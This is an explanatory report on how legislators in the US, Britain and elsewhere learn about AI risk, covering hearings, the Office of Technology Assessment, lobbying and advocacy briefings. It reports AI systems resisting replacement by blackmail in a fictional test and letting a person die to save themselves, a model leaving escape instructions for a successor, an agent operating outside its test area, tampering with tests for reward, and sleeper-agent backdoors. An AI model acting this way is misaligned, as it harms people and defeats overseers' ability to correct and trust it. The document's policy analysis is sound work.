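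Clark was referring to an experiment he had described earlier. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that another system would soon replace Claude and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI laboratory behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this behavior in the real world.

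Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, said he had read about the experiment in Clark's newsletter. He stressed that it was only an experiment, but seemed unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude. The mix-up did not affect his argument, but his worry that his own computer might use his banking data against him went well beyond what the test showed, because researchers had constructed Claude's motive and opportunity.

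Clark told Dunn not to worry, because companies did this research and published it. Dunn was not fully reassured, and asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark confirmed that researchers had built such "sleeper agents", which act normally until a trigger word or phrase appears, and said that checking one model for such behaviour would take a team about a month. Dunn had identified a real technical problem, but Clark's answer did not show that any Chinese company had hidden such behaviour in a model.

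"I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described a related test less accurately. He said that Anthropic had created an AI named Alex, which let a man named Kyle die to save itself. Clark explained that Anthropic had put its existing models into extreme scenarios, and that they only sometimes acted this way. Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes, and Clark gave one. Krishnamoorthi also announced a bill requiring AGI to be "aligned with human values". He did not say whose values or how anyone would check for alignment, which researchers had no reliable way to do.

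Other members changed what they had heard when they repeated it. Beall had called keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies "perhaps one of the most critical national security issues of our time". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, later told Beall that he had called AI the most important national security challenge of our time. But Johnson also sought a second opinion on whether safety would slow the United States down. He first asked Clark, who saw no trade-off and compared safety features to airbags, which help to sell cars. Johnson said he wanted to believe this, then put the question to Mahnken, who answered, "Absolutely."

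Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, warned that the Chinese company Zhipu wanted to lock "Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before the West could. He named no source. Transformer reported that OpenAI's global affairs team had published a piece about Zhipu that week, and the same seven words appear in it. Nunn or his staff may have taken the words from OpenAI, which competes with Zhipu, or Nunn and OpenAI may both have drawn on an earlier text. A researcher who counted the statement as evidence of Nunn's own knowledge would miss these possibilities.

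Nobody challenged Clark's forecast that "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Members did not ask what evidence supported it, although Clark's company had an interest in how Congress responded. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked when the government would need standard safety tests, Clark cited the forecast and said a year would be ideal. Tokuda asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of an advanced system, but had run out of time and had to request written answers.

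### The House of Lords in early 2026

Members of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, discussed similar dangers three times in January and February 2026. They focused mainly on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best human abilities in nearly all fields. They named their sources more often than the Americans did, so their claims are easier to trace.

In the debate on 8 January, five of the 12 peers who spoke before the minister cited Anthropic's research or its executives. Baroness Cass, an independent peer, quoted Clark and argued that if AI executives were worried, everyone should be. Her argument has some force because companies rarely advertise the dangers of their products, but a warning can also make a product sound powerful or encourage rules that suit the company.

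Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, described the blackmail experiment as a "glimpse of what losing control looks like". He said an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail "its managing engineer" after being told that it would be shut down. Like Dunn, he made clear that it was an experiment. He did not mention that it was set in a fictional company, so a listener could have imagined a real engineer receiving the threat. He also left out that Claude made the threat in only some of the scenarios.

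Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that developers grow modern AI systems instead of building them piece by piece. Beall had used the same comparison in Washington. The comparison describes training fairly, but Foster went too far in concluding that no one understands the systems at all. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, said that no technical solution to controlling superintelligence was in sight and credited ControlAI's briefings. She was right that nobody could guarantee control, but whether researchers were getting closer to a solution was disputed.

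Baroness Browning, a Conservative, cited a briefing in which the Institution of Engineering and Technology advised organisations to aim to exceed industry standards. She was struck that "industry" would ask for this. Her mistake was easy to find because she named her source. The institution is a professional body for engineers, so its advice did not show that AI companies wanted stricter rules.

Baroness Bennett, a Green, was more sceptical. She said that many experts saw hype in talk of AGI and that a growing number doubted whether language models could ever reach it. She named none of them, but experts do disagree about this. A scoring system that rewards concern about AGI would give her little credit for this knowledge.

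The ministers' replies also contained unclear claims. On 8 January Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI, had tested more than 30 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). On 3 February, according to Hansard, he said it had conducted more than 30 tests in "the last couple of months", and no peer asked him to explain. Both statements could be true, but the repeated number suggests that he had confused a running total of models with a recent count of tests.

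Peers handled forecasts badly that day. Leong said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was "expected" over the next couple of years, but he had described only a possibility that some experts saw, and had given a later date. A few minutes later Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said that most experts predicted AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. He cited no survey, and nobody asked for one. Berger's version suited her case for new regulation, and Ranger's suited his case for more government contracts for small AI companies.

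Viscount Colville, an independent peer, asked about a Californian law that requires developers of frontier models to report on catastrophic risks. He described the requirement correctly but called the law the California AI Transparency Act, which is the name of a separate law on identifying AI-generated content. A civil servant could have corrected that mistake in minutes. Errors about when advanced AI might arrive are more serious, because a government that expects superintelligence in two years would plan differently from one that expects AGI in the 2040s.

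Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer and Oxford engineering professor, used a source more carefully. He told the House that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had come out that day, described who had written it and cited its finding that AI was improving faster than anticipated. He then asked for a group of experts to study where this might lead. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, another peer had quoted the AI Security Institute's warning about irreversible loss of control on 26 January. The minister could not dismiss this as easily as a company's statement, because the institute is part of the government.

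The best unscripted challenge came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who advises a law firm on AI. When Leong said on 8 January that the government preferred to regulate AI where people use it, Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave developers of general-purpose AI "a free pass". He had found a gap in the policy, because a hospital can check how it uses a model but has little control over how the developer trained it. Leong replied that AI had many layers and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

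### Hearings later in 2026

The House committee returned to the subject in April 2026, with three witnesses from think tanks and none from an AI company. André Carson, the Democrat who opened the session with the chairman, said the 2025 hearing had made clear that the stakes of competing with China "could not be higher", according to a transcript from his office. Competition with China was the theme of the 2025 hearing's title, and most members had pursued it. At another congressional hearing in June, both parties again agreed on keeping America's lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

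The summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents prompted more specific questions. In August, House Democrats sent the company 23 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). One asked whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Whoever wrote this understood that one AI system might pass information to another, which is a more precise concern than a machine resisting shutdown. But the letter doesn't show how many of its signatories could have explained the question, and staff usually draft such letters.

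Although members' questions had become more precise, Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) found in September that members were still divided over how to respond, while senators from both parties negotiated over a possible bill. On 1 December, the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) was about how AI was improving American lives and advancing discovery. Committee leaders choose hearing titles, so the stated subject shows what they wanted to discuss but not what members knew about the risks.

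By December 2026, so many Canadian parliamentary committees were studying AI that MPs from several parties were interested in creating a permanent committee on it (Legree, 2026, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*). The existing studies covered AI's effects on different industries and groups of people. A permanent committee would let the same members question experts repeatedly, so they could notice when a witness's forecast had changed or an earlier answer had proved wrong.

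## How expert advice reaches legislators

A hearing gives each member only a few minutes with a witness. Advice also reaches legislators through parliamentary staff briefings, technologists on loan, training courses, lobbyists' memos and, increasingly, AI. What legislators learn depends partly on who starts and pays for each channel, how fast it works and whom it reaches. Some of the most detailed records come from the US Congress, which had an office to explain technology to its members but later closed it.

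### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees often took advice on a scientific programme from "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would also spend the money if Congress approved it. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It was an early technology assessment office, a body inside or attached to a legislature that explains technical subjects to its members. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history that the Congressional Research Service (Congress's research staff) updated in April 2020, describes how the OTA worked.

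A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Only the board, the director or a committee chair could start a study, so ordinary members could not commission one on their own. A chair could also act on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. Staff and contractors then consulted outside experts and interested groups, and wrote a report that set out options without recommending one.

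The OTA produced about 750 publications, or roughly 33 a year, including short background papers and memoranda as well as full assessments. Its budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $22 million in 1995, before a late cut of $0.7 million. From 1985, Congress capped its permanent staff at 143.

A common complaint about the OTA was that its reports took too long. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University said that broad studies and rigorous peer review meant a report could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said reports too often arrived well after the decisions they were meant to inform. The OTA also gave testimony and informal briefings, which were quicker.

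Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. Even a correct technical finding can look partisan when it contradicts a policy that one party is committed to. In 1984, for example, the office published a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and it refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw the paper. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls that year but accused some of its staff of setting out to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later said the analysts had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

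Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, after pledging to cut congressional staff. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the relevant House spending bill, said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had "done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work. Members considered moving most of the OTA's analysts to the Congressional Research Service at a cost of $15 million a year, but Congress ended the funding instead, and the office closed that September. The Harvard Ash Center (2024), a research centre on democracy, called the saving largely symbolic.

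The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) offers another explanation, that too few members ever used the OTA. The federation wants Congress to revive the office, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness. An interviewee in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* similarly said the office's support came from the committees that ordered its studies, not from rank-and-file members. Democrats had controlled the House, and therefore its committee chairs, for as long as the office had operated. When Republicans looked for cuts, many of them would have lost little by closing the office.

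### What took its place

Packard had named two agencies that could take over. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes briefings, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly audits federal programmes. The GAO published its first technology assessment, on biometrics at the border, in 2002, and had completed 16 by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The team also audits federal science programmes and publishes engineering guides, so not all of its staff write assessments.

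*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, by the GAO's acting head (Brown, 2026), lists 44 assessments that the agency had finished or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles and cover medicine, cybersecurity, natural hazards and several aspects of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. None of the titles mentions loss of control, biological weapons or foreign political influence, although a broad report, such as the one on generative AI's human effects, could briefly cover them.

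The team replaces some of what Congress lost. Its assessments offer policy options, as the OTA's did, and its two-page summaries suit readers who won't read a long report. But it has no board of legislators from both parties to defend it. As of 2020, it also had no law specifically covering this work, only instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

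The team's funding is also insecure. In 2025, proposed cuts put an estimated 2,200 GAO jobs at risk, and officials worried about the technology assessments, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office*. Congress instead kept the agency's main funding flat at $812 million. Because costs kept rising, Brown expected to have 10% fewer staff in 2027 than in late 2024, even if Congress granted a 5.9% increase. A draft bill described in the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) would write the technology team into law for ten years, with $13.4 million a year.

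The team also serves a Congress with fewer specialists of its own. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Beth Simone Noveck told a House subcommittee that committees had about 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at the GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration found a similar fall in committee staff, of 38% between 1981 and 2015. The 45% figure is a poorer guide to scientific expertise, because most of the staff it covers work at the GAO, which mainly does auditing. The GAO had 3,250 employees in 2019 and the research service had 543, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact sheet office of technology assessment*.

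Members' personal offices can't easily make up the difference. Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, said that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. That is about 150,000 for each of its 535 members. Each office pays the staff who answer these messages from the same allowance as the staff who study bills.

### Parliaments with their own advisers

British MPs and peers can draw on the Commons and Lords libraries and on the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which has written short, reviewed notes on technical subjects since 1989. The libraries can react quickly. The Commons briefing on AI safety, which Rough published on 12 October 2026, covered that summer's incidents with AI agents. It also explained a dispute between researchers who test a model in isolation and those who think its safety depends on where and how people use it. A company's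 briefing might leave this dispute out. The public can read the Commons briefing too, so a constituent or a lobbyist can point out any mistakes. But it only summarises other people's work.

Germany's Bundestag has had a technology assessment office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it, so the parliament can draw on scientists it doesn't employ. Transformer credits Germany with one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Such an office can therefore produce a study in much less than 18 months if its staff already know the field, though an early study doesn't prove that members read it.

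A panel of European Parliament members chooses subjects and commissions studies from outside researchers, with support from the parliament's research service. Austria's parliament commissioned the Austrian Academy of Sciences to monitor AI, and the November 2024 report warned about modified malicious code and personalised fraud, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). In both cases legislators choose the question and public money pays for the research, so the findings don't need a company's approval.

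These parliaments need somewhat different advice from Congress. In Britain and Germany, civil servants working for ministers draft most major bills, so members mainly need to know enough to find the weak points. Members of Congress and their aides write far more of the law themselves. A short neutral briefing may be enough for a member to question a minister about testing AI models, but an aide who has to define "frontier model" in a bill needs someone to check the wording.

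### Witnesses, forums and a task force

Committee leaders choose most of the witnesses at a hearing, so they largely decide which experts their colleagues hear. Jack Clark was the only one of the six witnesses at the House China committee's two AI hearings who worked for an AI company, but he took many of the technical questions. Companies can strongly influence a hearing even with one witness, because their staff have run the experiments that members want to hear about.

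Congress can also call its own experts. The GAO testified before 31 committees and subcommittees in fiscal year 2025, for a total of 46 times across all subjects, not just technology. Outside scientists can also help members prepare. Noveck described a scheme in which more than 600 volunteers contributed information and questions to over 40 congressional hearings. Brazil's Senate invites the public to submit questions for witnesses. It received 69,000 questions for 440 hearings in 2024, and they became much more useful when people with relevant experience were invited to contribute. Legislators who cannot tell whether a witness has dodged a technical question may do better asking a question written by a specialist.

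In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators, two of them Republicans, held nine "AI Insight Forums" at which senators heard from company executives, academics, union leaders and campaigners. Like the OTA's panels, the forums brought together people who disagreed. But they were closed to the public, so outsiders could not hear an executive's answer and correct it, as they can after a public hearing. The four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024.

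The House instead set up a task force to study AI in February 2024. Leaders of both parties appointed its members, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair, according to Lieu's office. Bill Foster and Don Beyer also joined, so the group included the four members with the technical training described earlier. Another member was Neal Dunn, who would question Clark about sleeper agents the next year. The task force reported in December 2024 with nearly two dozen legislative proposals, and Lieu and Obernolte later put many of them into a bill, according to PYMNTS. The work took ten months, about as long as some technology assessments, but afterward the members could explain the subject to colleagues. The task force was temporary, so a new Congress had to decide again who would keep up with AI.

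Researchers sometimes approach legislators uninvited. In July 2026 an Oxford team told British MPs that the UK hosted about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but controlled only about 0.1%. The charity Sense About Science organised the briefing and a public research fund supported the team, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A Commons committee published a report with similar conclusions the next day, too soon for the briefing to have shaped it.

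### Fellows, boot camps and group chats

A fellowship places an expert in a legislator's office for a limited time, and someone other than the office usually pays the fellow. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Unlike a witness, a fellow is available to advise on an amendment that arrives the night before a vote. But the benefit goes mostly to the host office, and much of it is lost when the fellow leaves.

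Critics told Transformer that such programmes too often had links to the technology industry. Much of Horizon's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by a co-founder of Facebook and concerned about AI catastrophes. Such a funder may have no product to protect, but it may still influence which risks a fellow thinks worth a legislator's time. Kosar thought the fellowships were good on the whole, but asked why Congress relied on outside money for people it could hire itself. Publishing each programme's donors would help members judge a fellow's advice, but it would not fund a permanent expert.

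Other programmes train the staff that members already have. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, runs an AI fellowship for mid-career conservative staff. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The foundation's chief economist, Samuel Hammond, said congressional aides tell him, "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI."

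Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) holds a three-day boot camp for congressional staff. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 taught sessions that August, on subjects from chips and energy to health care. One was about making AI safe and robust, and another, on AI agents, included security flaws and the delegation of control. Aides from both parties and both chambers attended, including people who worked for Lieu, Obernolte and Senator Ted Cruz. One aide's portfolio combined AI with energy, the environment, agriculture, transport and infrastructure. Three days is a long time for someone with that job to spend on AI, and they would still have little time to keep up with it afterwards.

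Most of the speakers were academics, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at the second evening's dinner. Hammond used Nvidia as an example of a company whose experts have a stake in the rules, in its case the rules on selling chips. Some speakers with university posts also had business interests. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, chaired the board of Google's parent company, and Fei-Fei Li ran an AI company. The speakers' biographies in the programme listed these connections.

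Legislators also advise one another. Nine Democratic state legislators from seven states belong to a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, founded it in 2025 after noticing that lobbyists were "sometimes saying different things to different people". The members compare what they hear. When Bores was working on New York's AI safety law, others in the group worried that a weakened section on outside audits would become the most any state could demand. Partly for that reason, Bores and a co-sponsor left the section for another bill.

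The chat is free and works within minutes. It can expose a lobbyist who tells legislators in different states different stories, but it is less useful against a false claim that every lobbyist repeats. The group has no Republicans. Its members are state legislators, so it is at most a model for what national legislators could do.

### Lobbying as free help

Besides asking for votes, lobbyists supply free research, draft clauses and briefings to legislators who lack the staff to produce their own. Political scientists call this help an information subsidy. Suppose a senator wants companies to report serious AI accidents but has only one aide to cover technology and five other subjects. A company sends the aide a draft that defines a "serious" accident as one that kills someone. If the aide uses this definition, the company will have excluded near misses from the bill without changing the senator's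 mind about reporting.

Free help from lobbyists has the most effect on legislators who already want to act but lack the time, so counting how often lobbyists change votes would understate their influence. Some House Democrats warned in a letter that gaps in expertise gave companies "an easy opportunity" to take over technical support (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2023). Campaign groups such as ControlAI also supply briefings, and they may want to advance a cause, build a reputation or win a future grant.

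According to Transformer, disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than the OTA's last budget, which Transformer puts at $45 million in today's money. Only part of Meta's and Google's spending concerned AI, because they also lobby on privacy, competition and many other issues. The figures may also leave out other ways companies influence legislators, such as paying for research or sending an executive to speak at a dinner.

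Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, so a legislator who refused to hear from them would write worse rules. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *Congress lost partner in tech policy to its detriment* (2025), said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could advise Congress on a technology before special interests had grown around it "like barnacles". Well-funded interests have already formed around AI, so any new adviser would start work among them.

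### AI as an adviser

Policymakers increasingly consult AI. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in 2026, and 27% said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. Their most common uses included background research (42%) and writing or editing documents (40%).

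Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% against 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their views (30% against 23%). Among Democrats, 13% said they did not use it in their daily work at all, compared with 5% of Republicans. The survey covered senior staff and policymakers in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, so the 27% is not an estimate for elected members.

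A chatbot answers in seconds, at any hour, and aides can ask it to explain the same point repeatedly without embarrassment. Even offices that could never commission a technology assessment can afford to use a chatbot. But the companies that make the leading chatbots are also the companies that many AI bills would regulate. The survey does not show that chatbots slant their answers on AI policy, and a chatbot might well give a fairer account than its maker's lobbyist. Errors are a more immediate risk, as the Copilot mistake that misled British MPs showed. An aide with some technical training is more likely to notice such errors, so offices still need their own expertise.

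### Whether to rebuild in-house expertise

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office just by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. Representative Mark Takano requested the same sum in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano* (2024), and Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) repeated the request. In October 2026 Takano introduced a bill to create a new Congressional Office of Technology, with Obernolte, Foster, Beyer and Casten among its supporters. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks.

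Supporters of a permanent office argue that Congress should not have to learn about a technology from the people selling it. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) compares relying on companies to relying on a salesman's study notes. A permanent office could also compare a company's forecast with what the same company told Congress two years earlier, which a fellow on a short placement or a newly elected member would struggle to do.

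Cost is a weak objection to a new advisory office when compared with the whole federal budget, but estimates of the price vary widely. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would now cost nearer $100 million a year than $45 million. The $6 million that members keep requesting is about 13% of the OTA's last budget in today's money, and the new bill specifies no funding. An office that had to answer 535 members within two weeks on a small budget might quickly disappoint them, but politicians are reluctant to ask for more money because voters often assume that Congress has too many staff.

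Another objection is that the office could come to serve the companies or parties whose interests it should assess. Takano's bill would allow the office to borrow scientists and engineers from universities, research groups and industry for up to a year. They would bring recent knowledge of AI, and Congress could hardly afford to hire them at company salaries, but some would expect to return to an AI company afterwards. A board with members from both parties would offer some protection, though such a board did not stop the accusations over missile defence.

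LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA?* questions whether an agency designed in 1972 would suit today's much-changed Congress, and points out that the OTA's reports often took years. The two-week deadline would get answers to more members in time, but it would leave little room for the panels and peer review that had made the OTA credible. The Federation of American Scientists cites research on this kind of trade-off by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues. They found that useful scientific advice must bear on a current decision, be technically sound and seem fair to people on different sides, and that improving one of these usually weakens another.

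In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration proposed a compromise in which Congress would strengthen the GAO and the Congressional Research Service and add a small advisory office to help committees hire experts and use the advice they received. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill for such an office. The academy did not assess whether to revive the OTA, partly because Congress had declined to revive it for more than two decades.

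The GAO's record supports the most serious objection, that members neglect the advice they already have. In fiscal year 2025 the GAO helped members with briefings, data or comments on bills a little over 640 times, and 218 of those concerned the law on government spending. That leaves about 420 on all other subjects, fewer than one per member. But members and witnesses also cited the agency's work in more than 185 hearings where it did not testify, so its work is used more than the number of requests suggests. Members may have asked so seldom because they did not want neutral advice, because they did not know it was available or because it came too late. A trial offering every member answers within two weeks would help separate these explanations, because if members still seldom asked, delay could not be the reason.

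## What people who brief legislators report

Legislators ask questions in private that they would avoid on camera, so the people who brief them can notice confusion that surveys and transcripts miss. But briefers usually want something from the legislators they describe. The most detailed accounts come from ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence and briefed peers before the Lords debates of early 2026. ControlAI asks donors to fund more meetings, so it benefits if readers believe that legislators know little about the danger and that a short meeting can change their minds.

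### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, described meetings with over 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Slightly more than a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most of this group had done little more than use a chatbot for simple tasks, such as getting help with a speech.

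García Martínez mentions no test or questionnaire behind the estimate, so it is an impression formed in conversation. It covers both national and devolved legislators, but it implies that at least about 70% of the national ones were only somewhat familiar with AI. Eighty percent of the 70 people is 56, and even if those 56 included all of the roughly 23 devolved members, the other 33 would be among the 47 MPs and peers. The estimate is similar to the result of Appraise's 2023 poll, in which 77% of MPs did not claim to understand AI's implications, although that poll used a different question and covered a different parliament.

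García Martínez thought a shortage of staff was the main obstacle. MPs typically had three to five aides, many of them busy with constituents' problems, while some peers had none. Few aides knew much about AI, and most of those who wanted to learn more said they lacked the time. Parliamentarians and aides welcomed a meeting where they could ask "silly questions". Several said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

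García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the total had reached 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of devolved legislatures 22%. That is at most 59 MPs, or 9% of the House of Commons. García Martínez had expected meetings to differ by party, but found that they differed more by whether the lawmaker had a background in computer science, had previously worked on environmental problems or had a child working in technology.

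### What parliamentarians got wrong

García Martínez reported several mistaken beliefs without counting how many people held each one. Parliamentarians were "very surprised" to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. Programmers specify what ordinary software does, but developers train an AI model partly by rewarding good results, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. For example, if a company rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, a model that tampers with the tests earns the same reward as one that fixes the program. Training can therefore produce deception that nobody wanted.

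This mistake could lead to a bad law. A legislator who imagines a rogue programmer might make it a crime to build deception into an AI system. In the coding example, prosecutors would have nobody to charge. A law requiring models to be tested for deception before release would be more likely to catch the problem.

Some people also assumed that an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme, which means to pursue a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. But a chess program can set a trap without any feelings about its opponent, because it only has to calculate which moves lead to a win. A system that can predict its supervisors' reactions may calculate that hiding something serves its goal better than revealing it. Whether an AI system could be conscious is a separate and much harder question, and a legislator who thought scheming required consciousness might dismiss evidence from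 safety tests for the wrong reason.

One parliamentarian believed that company boards would stop any AI project with unacceptable risks, adding, "That is what boards are for!" A board can do this only if its members know about the danger, agree that it is unacceptable and are willing to accept what the company would lose by stopping. Directors may also judge a risk by what it could do to the company, although most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that an OpenAI agent was outside its test area for a week in the summer of 2026 before the company realised. No board could have intervened during that week. García Martínez attributes the belief about boards to only one person, so it may be less common than the other two.

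Other reactions were closer to judgements than factual errors. An aide told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The aide may have described their own experience fairly, but a few casual requests are a poor test of what the best models can do. Others doubted that governments could manage powerful AI when they had failed to keep videos of suicides off the internet. This was a reasonable concern about enforcement, which a better explanation of how AI works would not resolve.

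### Visits to congressional offices

In the second report, García Martínez quotes an American advocate who visited congressional offices in 2024 and 2025. In December 2024, people in at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In February 2025 the advocate met a member of the House who did not know that language models are hard to interpret. In April the director of a member's district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is.

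The February meeting is the most relevant to AI safety. A member who thinks engineers can read a model's reasoning may expect an inspector to check a model the way an accountant checks a company's books, and may see little need for research into better methods. The offices surprised by the whistleblower laws had misunderstood the law, which Congress's own lawyers can explain. The district director may have understood data centres and wanted a leaflet for constituents. The advocate used these examples to argue that AI safety groups should spend more on advocacy and less on research, so they had a reason to choose striking ones.

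*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, is an earlier account from the months after ChatGPT's release, when Congress was only starting to pay attention to AI. It discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Most of the staffers were junior or mid-level aides. They asked what a large language model was, how it differed from other kinds of AI and how many companies were developing the most advanced systems. They also asked how to regulate AI without holding back innovation or losing to China.

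Akash had expected people to laugh at the idea of human extinction, but few aides had firm views on it and some were already worried. But only about 10% of offices were thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's, and Akash counted about four aides who cared a lot about extinction and could help move legislation. Many others were glad someone else was working on the problem. They wanted to see draft bills, which Akash had not brought. A British parliamentarian made a similar complaint to García Martínez: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

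Akash warned that aides are supposed to be kind to visitors, so their thanks proved little. A reader with experience of Washington was harsher, commenting on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that offices hire many aides for their "skill at pretending that they're listening". The aides' basic questions are stronger evidence than their praise, since few people would pretend not to know about language models to be polite.

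The British and American accounts agree that many offices lacked basic knowledge, but they are not fully independent. Akash had helped draft the 2023 statement on extinction risk that ControlAI later used to open its briefings, and everyone involved wanted legislators to take that risk seriously. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used different evidence, scoring members of Congress on their public statements, and also found that awareness of AGI was "not widespread".

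### What a signature shows

ControlAI asks the parliamentarians it briefs to sign a statement. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They praise the benefits of specialised AI and warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. One in three of the people briefed by May 2025 had signed, although aides and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

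García Martínez treats a public signature as a sign that a parliamentarian understands the issue and cares about it. Signing carries some political risk, so it is better evidence of concern than polite thanks after a meeting. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because a member can agree with all three parts of the statement without knowing how a model learns or why control might fail. A member can also sign without wanting a ban, which the statement does not mention.

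The briefings give legislators a reason to defer to experts. García Martínez recommends starting with the 2023 statement and its list of signatories because a policy adviser lacks the authority to make the case alone. Parliamentarians read down the list, and some remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Deferring to experts can be sensible for a legislator with 45 minutes to spend on the subject. But the list doesn't show how many experts disagreed or refused to sign, so a careful member would also ask for the names of experts who disagree.

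ControlAI also teaches parliamentarians phrases they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". García Martínez reasons that members must be able to explain their position to colleagues and constituents in their own words. But a member can repeat the phrase without being able to say what "grown" means, and in the Lords, Baroness Foster drew too strong a conclusion from the same comparison.

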